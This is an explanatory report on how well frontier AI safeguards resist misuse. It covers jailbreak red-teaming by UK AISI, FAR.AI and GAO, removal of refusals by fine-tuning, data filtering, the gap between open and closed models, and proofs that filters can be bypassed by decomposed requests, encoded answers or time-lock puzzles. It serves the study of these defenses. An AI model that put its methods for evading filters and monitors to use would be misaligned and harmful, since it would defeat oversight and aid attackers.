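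UK AISI attributes this kind of progress to extra layers of safeguards, including better safety training and real-time monitoring, and to companies working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It expects a novice would take far longer than its experts did. Still, seven hours is about one working day, which would not deter a skilled and determined attacker. Two unnamed systems are also too few to establish how fast the industry is improving.

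According to the same report, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, while others released at about the same time took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The difficulty also varied by topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other topics.

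This gap probably has two causes. Developers build some monitoring systems to detect only one type of misuse, which leaves other types to the remaining layers. Cybersecurity is also a harder topic to block because many people have legitimate reasons to ask about it.

UK AISI found only a weak link between how capable a model is and how hard it is to trick. It took attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan and compared how often they succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for instance if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not. According to UK AISI, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying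 them.

By the time of the report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. These results predate Fable 5, against which the institute made only partial progress in a short test before launch. The test was too short to show whether the institute would have succeeded with more time.

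UK AISI has continued to find weaknesses in newer systems. The New York Times reported in spring 2026 that Davies and his team had bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The newspaper did not report how many different requests the method worked on.

UK AISI argues that safeguards are still useful because strong defenses on the most capable models can delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and defenders time to prepare.

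### What an automated search costs

FAR.AI measured effort in dollars and ran the same attacks on models from four companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started with 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,500 combinations. A computer assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

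They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half made the harmful purpose plain. The other half, which outside specialists reviewed, asked for technical details that have little legitimate use but didn't say what they were for. A filter that reacted only to stated bad intentions would have done well on the first half and badly on the second.

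Running every attack on every request for all four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the researchers tested in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each area and kept it for that area if it worked on at least four. They then tried it on 24 new requests and kept it if it worked on at least half. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as universal for that model and area if it worked on at least 54 (75%).

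The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one area when FAR.AI tested the models in the summer of 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
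| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The highest cost estimate is more than 200 times the lowest. For cyber requests alone, the estimate for Grok 4.5 was even lower, at $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results.

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal in some area, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer designed. Someone that experienced would hardly need repeated tries. The red-teamer's attacks did best in nearly the same places as the random ones, which suggests that the red-teamer mostly exploited weaknesses a random search would also have found.

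A newer version was not always safer. In biology, 10 of the expert-designed attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Two older models from the other companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had none in any area.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower limit on what a search of this kind would cost. Nobody broke either model for that amount, and the true cost could be much higher. By the formula for repeated tries, if 3 in every 1,000 random attacks worked on a model, a tester who drew 1,000 of them would still have a 5% chance of seeing every one fail. Finding no successful attack in 1,000 tries therefore rules out a high success rate but not a low one, which is why a test like this can only set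 a limit.

The $58 figure also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software for combining and testing attacks, which an ordinary criminal would have to build or find. Timm and colleagues consider the figures meaningful for comparing how hard the models are to jailbreak, but not as an absolute price for attackers without those tools. But a skilled attacker would probably do better than a random search, so their cost could be lower.

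The most important omission from the test is attacks that adjust to the target's responses. The researchers used only attacks fixed in advance because adaptive ones cost too much to run on so many requests. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore good evidence that they resist recombined public techniques, but weak evidence about how they would fare against a well-funded team that adapts its attacks.

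Automated graders classified each answer as a success or a failure. On a sample of 600 answers labeled by hand by members of FAR.AI's red team, the graders matched the human labels 89% of the time. They labeled 2.3% of failures as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If they missed the same share in the main test, an attack that worked on 85% of the requests would have scored about 65% and would not have counted as universal. The true number of universal jailbreaks may therefore be higher than the table suggests. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not affect the comparison between models, which is plausible given how large the gap was.

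The graders checked that answers were relevant, specific and detailed, but not that they were correct. The count therefore measures how often the safeguards failed, and some of the answers may have been useless to an attacker.

The $58 matters most to the public when Grok 4.5 can do the dangerous task about as well as its better-defended competitors. For tasks that only the strongest model can do, the attacker has to pay the higher price.

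### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 covers cyberattacks and weapons that could cause mass casualties. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered example of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets a model to give usable help in these areas.

FAR.AI set this level by looking at what the industry already does. Other developers have publicly described the necessary defenses and use them in their own products, so a company can meet the standard without inventing anything. Timm and colleagues recommend several such defenses:

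- monitoring the reasoning that a model produces before its answer
- detecting signs of danger in the model's internal computations
- filtering requests and answers separately, including disguised text and harmful purposes spread over several messages
- training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's
- testing combinations of jailbreaks, since a defense that stops each technique alone may fail when an attacker uses several together.

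Failing the standard is strong evidence that a developer has not done enough, because its competitors have already solved the same problem. Passing is much weaker evidence of safety, because the standard doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the target, many other kinds of harm, or dangerous actions that a model takes without anyone jailbreaking it.

Another risk is that developers will train their models to resist the listed techniques without making them much more secure against other attacks. FAR.AI has kept back some attacks and plans to update the standard as methods change, but these measures only partly address the problem.

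*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test most closely. Both uses fit what the standard can measure, but FAR.AI expressly does not claim that a pass proves a model is safe to release to anyone.

### Covert tests of consumer products

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, instead wanted to know whether someone using common techniques could get the products the public uses every day to help with an attack. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already stated that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

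GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests the agency's staff ran in spring 2026 on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used platforms at the time. GAO chose two scenarios with the help of experts: a homemade bomb intended to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and identified them by letter instead of name in the results.

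All four platforms produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, including specific targets and methods. In every case, GAO's prompts set off safeguards, including refusals, the removal of information and account suspensions, but GAO got past them with common bypass techniques. Each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the information was good enough to use.

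This last step makes the GAO tests more realistic than a test that stops once a model has answered. Even so, a model that produces a workable plan may add little to what a person could already do, since they might have been able to put together a similar plan from maps, news reports and other public material.

The tests are also too small to compare the platforms. They used one scenario per platform, so a difference between two platforms might come from the scenario, the tester or luck. A single successful bypass could come from a platform that fails nearly every time or from one that usually blocks such attempts. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The tests do show that none of the four products could be relied on to stop a determined user in spring 2026.

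### Why the results do not contradict one another

GAO, UK AISI and FAR.AI measured different things, which is why their findings seem to conflict. GAO got past the safeguards of Claude and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours each, and UK AISI got past those of a ChatGPT model in about six hours. FAR.AI then tried 1,500 attacks on the newest Claude and GPT models and found no universal jailbreak.

| Test | Models | Topics | Attackers | What counted as success |
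|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, trends report | Two leading systems from 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | Expert red team | A universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI, as reported by The New York Times | The newest ChatGPT model in spring 2026 | Hacking | Expert red team | Getting hacking tips |
| Timm and colleagues | Four leading models, summer 2026 | Five areas of weapons and cyber misuse | Software running fixed attacks, some of them expert-designed | Success on at least 75% of requests in one area |
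| GAO | Four consumer platforms, spring 2026 | A bombing or an attack on the electrical grid | Staff using common techniques | One usable attack plan |

The definition of success alone could explain much of the difference. FAR.AI would not count a technique that works on 40% of harmful requests as a universal jailbreak, because that is below its 75% threshold. But someone who needed only one answer, and could ask for it in five sufficiently different ways, would have about a 92% chance of getting it with that technique. A product can therefore have no universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's sense and still fail a test like GAO's.

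FAR.AI's attacks also did not adapt to the model's responses. They could include follow-up messages, but these were written beforehand. By contrast, a person who receives a refusal can think about why it happened and change course, as can a program built to adapt.

GAO ran its tests before Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have faced weaker safeguards. It also asked about different subjects. A company may concentrate its strictest filters on biology and cybersecurity, and a plan to damage the grid with firearms might not trigger them. UK AISI's two tests also covered different subjects, so its figures of seven hours in biology and six in hacking are not evidence that safeguards weakened between them.

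How well a model appears to resist jailbreaks depends heavily on the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the same model. OpenAI measured the model's own refusals on jailbreaks that the company chose. FAR.AI attacked the product through its API, where classifiers can stop a request that the model would have answered.

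GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests in the same set, so the share that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, and cites internal and external testing.

This is encouraging, but the 8.5% figure doesn't show that an attacker would get through after a few dozen attempts, as the formula for repeated tries would suggest. OpenAI selected the jailbreaks used in the test, and a real attacker's first ideas may be much less effective. The attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and avoid a ban. The refusal rate can't be compared directly with UK AISI's results because it doesn't measure how many hours an expert would need.

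Safeguards will stay difficult to compare as long as each tester chooses its own measure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to test how well their systems withstand attack, but it does not specify how many messages an attack should involve or which methods to include, according to SiliconANGLE. A company could therefore test its model against single messages and report a high refusal rate, leaving customers and officials with little idea of how the model would respond to the thousandth attempt.

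## Removing safeguards by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, whereas a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so its refusals return when the next conversation starts.

### Why further training undoes refusals

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and it picks up chemistry, programming and whatever else the text covers. In later stages, the developer teaches it to answer helpfully and decline dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that these later stages mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and that an ability is extremely hard to remove once pretraining has created it.

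Refusal training changes which requests a model answers much more than it changes its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who described the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. An attacker who wants help with chemistry only has to change the wrapper, which takes far less training than teaching the model chemistry.

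Fine-tuning does not alter the separate classifiers, so how much protection survives depends on whether the developer or the user runs the model afterwards.

### Fine-tuning services

By 2023, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API, and Meta had released the weights of its Llama models. Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training. Even common, harmless datasets weakened it somewhat, so a company could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests just by teaching it to write in the company's style.

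A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the customer's examples, add its own safety examples during training, and test or repair the finished model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that defenses applied during or after fine-tuning require control of the process, so they mainly suit commercial services.

Inspecting the fine-tuning examples helps, but may not be enough. *DataShield* (2026) sampled 10,000 examples from two public collections of instructions and answers, discarded the 20% that seemed most likely to weaken safety, and fine-tuned models on the rest. This reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded, but some models were still much less safe than before fine-tuning.

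The damage also varied by model. One full collection had no obvious effect on Llama 3 but severely weakened Qwen2.5. The experiments used open models, so they don't show how well the checks in any commercial service work.

A customer may also remove the refusals on purpose. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which attackers built training data that passed a service's checks but taught the model harmful behavior. A test of the finished model might miss this behavior if it appears only in circumstances the tester doesn't think to try. The developer would then have to rely on its classifiers and monitoring, or shut the altered model down.

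### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these controls. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that the loss is permanent. Deleting the original download page would not affect existing copies, which people can share.

Hossain and colleagues tested how well refusals in 21 open-weight models, most of them small, survive nine kinds of tampering. They tried many training settings for each attack. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test.

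Every model had at least one weakness that pushed its harmfulness score above 0.74. The limit on lost knowledge makes this result more meaningful, because careless fine-tuning can produce a model that complies with every request but retains little knowledge. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harmfulness score got 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%.

Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93.

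The researchers also tested defenses that developers can build into a model before release, and none withstood the full set of attacks. One defense, TAR, lowered the worst score for a Llama model by 0.12, but the protected model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected one.

Another defense, Booster, looked excellent against a deliberately weak attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. It cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, though, the scores were 0.82 or higher for every version of the two defenses tested this way. Developers of a defense can therefore make it look strong by testing it against a weak attacker. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the best methods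 at several hundred. (In each step, the model adjusts its weights after seeing a small batch of examples.)

Once one person has fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals and published the result, anyone can download it, so most would-be attackers don't need to do the fine-tuning themselves. "Uncensored" versions of many open models are already available.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Since anyone can remove an open model's refusals, how often it refuses is a poor measure of the risk of releasing it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker as a skilled team with millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

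Researchers fine-tuned a model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it performed as well as before on general tests such as GPQA. Fine-tuning can therefore remove refusals without the loss of ability that often comes with a jailbreak.

The researchers then tried to increase the model's dangerous abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. In biology, a High rating means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

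In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, it did worse than o3 on every test that could distinguish the two. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The extra cybersecurity training made little difference, partly because the original model had never refused these tasks. Its failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up too soon.

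According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the larger gpt-oss model did not reach High capability even after this fine-tuning. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

This is a much better test of an open model than counting refusals, but a real attacker might do better than Wallace and colleagues, who acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were fairly simple. They also did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

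They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models, since a series of small additions could eventually produce a very dangerous model. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss depended on the model being too weak to do serious harm even without its safeguards, an argument that would not work for a model with the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

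Developers might make tampering harder by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Fine-tuning could not then uncover that knowledge, so an attacker would have to teach it to the model.

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford, tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to restore some harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

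The filtered models knew much less about the biology of potential weapons, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned them on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words and pieces of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

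Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated encyclopedia text also did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly defeated one of the leading safeguards that developers add later. Filtering could therefore help prevent the accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues found.

But a filtered model can still use information it is given, and the filtered models performed well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse.

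Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model may be harder in cybersecurity than in biology, because finding and exploiting software flaws draws on ordinary programming knowledge. A developer could hardly remove that knowledge from a model it wants to sell to programmers.

### How much the attacker has to pay

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* with ten thousand steps of fine-tuning would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable training data.

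O'Brien and colleagues expected data to be the main obstacle, and they estimate that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work. This is compatible with the earlier estimate, which covers the computing, because theirs mainly covers the data. But if the first attacker publishes the dataset or the altered model, the cost to everyone else falls to almost nothing.

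Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from UK AISI, also ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. When the researchers trained models without any viral proteins, the largest ones became noticeably worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but performed about as well as before on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 at most. The sequences came from a public database, so collecting the data would not be much of an obstacle here.

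Rathi and Radford tested a stronger form of filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computation. The word-level filter also did less damage to related knowledge of biology.

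Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by training the model to be bad at medicine. They removed the documents most related to medicine from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they reversed the training for one step to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. An attacker needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning to restore their largest model's medical knowledge as with filtering alone.

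This was still only about 2.1 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the model's original training. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues asked a model questions about biological threats.

In several of these experiments, the protection grew stronger as the models got larger, but none of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the trend continues in the most capable ones. Removing only part of the relevant training data may also achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction.

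For now, these methods make tampering harder but still feasible. They would deter a casual user more than a determined group with expert help.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger from removable safeguards depends on what the model can do without them. UK AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. It used 70 short cybersecurity tasks and several simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. The network results in the table come from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

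| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

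UK AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its setup for them. However, the simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with little money could therefore afford many more attempts with the weaker model.

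The gap varies by subject. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a broader range of abilities and estimated that it was about 8 months behind the leading models.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, narrowed the gap further in some respects. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

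Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks. The best US models did so in 20 on average.

### Chinese models and jailbreaks

CAISI also tests whether Chinese models refuse harmful requests. GovConExec reported that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models.

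CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. In biology, it answered more sensitive questions than the US models but fewer than other Chinese models.

However, GLM-5.2 never refused to develop exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks, which did not state a malicious purpose. An attacker might not need a jailbreak if they left their intentions out of the request. According to UK AISI and CAISI, the safeguards on the newer Kimi K3 also did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on networks.

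CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any classifiers that Z.ai might use in its own service, while the US models had theirs switched on. The comparison fairly represents what a user of the downloaded model would face, but it may understate the protection in Z.ai's service. The scores matter less for an open model than for a closed one because, as CAISI notes, people who host the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks.

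### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

Restricting a closed model may seem pointless if attackers can download a comparable one within months and cheaply remove its refusals. Legitimate users lose access or put up with false alarms, while attackers only have to wait. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reports that Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, put open models five to seven months behind the frontier, and that open models' progress could complicate regulators' efforts to respond to AI-powered attacks.

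Governments could also try to restrict open models, but they cannot recall published weights, and there is no consensus that they should try. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes how Kimi K3 delighted technologists and alarmed national security officials. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, dismissed the concerns and said people should use excellent open models.

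The argument for restricting closed models anyway is that defenders can use the extra months. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers may exploit the flaw before anyone fixes it. If defenders get it five months earlier, the software maker can find the flaw and release a fix, and hospitals have time to install it. The flaw is then much less useful to attackers by the time an open model can find it. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare in this way.

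The delay helps only if defenders have access to the stronger model and act on what it finds. A hospital that takes a year to install updates would still be exposed after five months. A restriction that also shut out the people who fix software would waste much of the time it gained. The benefit is less certain in biology, which often has no equivalent of a quick software update. UK AISI's measurements cover only cybersecurity.

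Officials also cannot count on the gap staying at 4 to 7 months. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. If the gap held, open models would match them between August and November 2026, but UK AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3 fell well short of the two models in July, but only about three months had passed, so its results do not show whether the gap will hold.

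The case for restriction is therefore strongest for abilities that no open model yet has, such as the most advanced exploit writing. It is much weaker for tasks that people can already do with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 on their own machines. Officials would need to keep checking which abilities open models have. By June, an open model had matched the February 2026 version of Claude Opus on UK AISI's short tasks.

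## Whether a filter can be made impossible to bypass

A developer could make a filter impossible to bypass by having it block every request, but then nobody could use the model. The hard part is blocking everything harmful while letting everything harmless through. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) calls a filter that does both "exact".

The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* suggested in June 2026 that officials might be demanding an unhackable model. However, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described a narrower demand to fix one jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Several arguments support that view, but they rest on different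 assumptions, and none shows that a particular filter is easy to bypass.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Suppose a security engineer and a thief ask a model, in the same words, to write an exploit for the same flaw. A filter that checks only the text must either allow both requests or block both. A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the thief from the engineer.

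The argument depends on the developer wanting to serve the engineer. Anthropic intends to block everyone from exploit writing and other high-risk work until it has better ways to give access only to trustworthy users. It also prohibits some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evading security software, because they help attackers much more than they help defenders.

The argument also assumes that the developer knows nothing about the user. A developer that has checked who the engineer is and who authorized the work can treat the two requests differently. The argument therefore shows that a filter on text alone will make mistakes with dual-use requests, but the developer can still choose whether to err toward blocking legitimate requests or allowing harmful ones.

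### How rare attackers make false alarms common

The rarer malicious requests are, the more harmless requests a filter blocks for each malicious one it stops. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 request in 100,000 is malicious and that a filter catches every malicious request but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, the filter blocks all 100 malicious ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, or about 1,000 harmless requests for each malicious one.

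A block is therefore weak evidence against the person who triggered it. If staff spent two minutes reviewing each blocked request, they would need about 33 hours to find one malicious request. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.001% for the filter to block as many malicious requests as harmless ones.

A second check, like the second stage of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, can reduce false alarms. If a more careful classifier re-examined everything the first one flagged and cleared 99% of the false alarms, about 10 harmless requests would remain blocked for each malicious one. But if both checks must agree before the filter blocks a request, an attacker has to fool only one of them.

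Fixing a known bypass can increase false alarms. Anthropic retrained its classifier to stop the technique described in the Amazon report. The new version blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

An attacker may not need to ask for anything forbidden. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that many harmful things consist of parts that are harmless alone. Ransomware, one of their examples, locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but its individual functions can be benign. If a user requests the parts in separate conversations and the filter judges each conversation alone, every request may pass.

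Splitting a task works only if the task divides into parts that the filter allows and the user knows which parts to request and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that needing this knowledge can be a serious obstacle. In an extreme case, a model that will output any letter of the alphabet can supply the parts of every forbidden text, but only someone who already knows the text can put the letters in order. Splitting therefore probably helps a skilled attacker more than a beginner.

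A weaker model without safeguards might supply some of the missing skill. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes an attacker who runs such a model privately and sends only harmless-looking subtasks to a stronger, protected one. It gives the example of people seeking remote jobs under false identities who asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions. No single request reveals the fraud, so the paper argues that developers have to track requests across conversations.

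Tracking fails if the developer cannot tell which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, consider an attacker who uses several accounts that the developer cannot connect. If three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program, the developer's records could look the same whether the accounts belong to three unrelated programmers or to one attacker, because the attacker combines the answers outside the service.

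Sun and colleagues also tested ten defenses on 91 harmful tasks, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They wanted defenses that blocked at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defense either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task that were new to the defenses, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt.

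The researchers included only tasks that they could divide into requests a filter should allow, so these figures don't show how many harmful tasks can be split this way. They also let the attacker open new accounts that the developer could not connect to the old ones. In practice, a developer can make new accounts expensive or check users' identities, and Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defense needs measures of this kind.

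### Messages the filter cannot interpret

A filter can also fail because a message that is meaningful to the model and the user looks meaningless or innocent to the filter. Glukhov and colleagues prove an extreme case of this for filters that check only the model's answers. If the model can write its answer in any code the user chooses, any harmless-looking answer might be an encoded harmful one. The filter could then guarantee that no harmful answer gets through only by blocking every answer.

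The proof assumes that the model can use any code without mistakes, and it does not cover filters that also check the user's request. Many products do check requests, but their filters usually do much less computing than the model, because a filter as large as the model would make every answer much more expensive. UK AISI described a practical example of this weakness, in which a model could read a code that its weaker monitor could not.

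Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no faster filter can close the gap in computing. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve. In the classic version, the solver has to find the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to square a number *t* times in a row, which more computers can't speed up.

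With a suitable *t*, the model has enough time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not. An attacker could then use the puzzle to hide a harmful request inside a message that the filter cannot distinguish from an innocent one. The proof needs four assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles really are slow to solve, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot examine the model's internal computations.
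- Innocent messages vary enough for the attacker to imitate them.
- The model finds the hidden request, solves the puzzle and does what the request asks.

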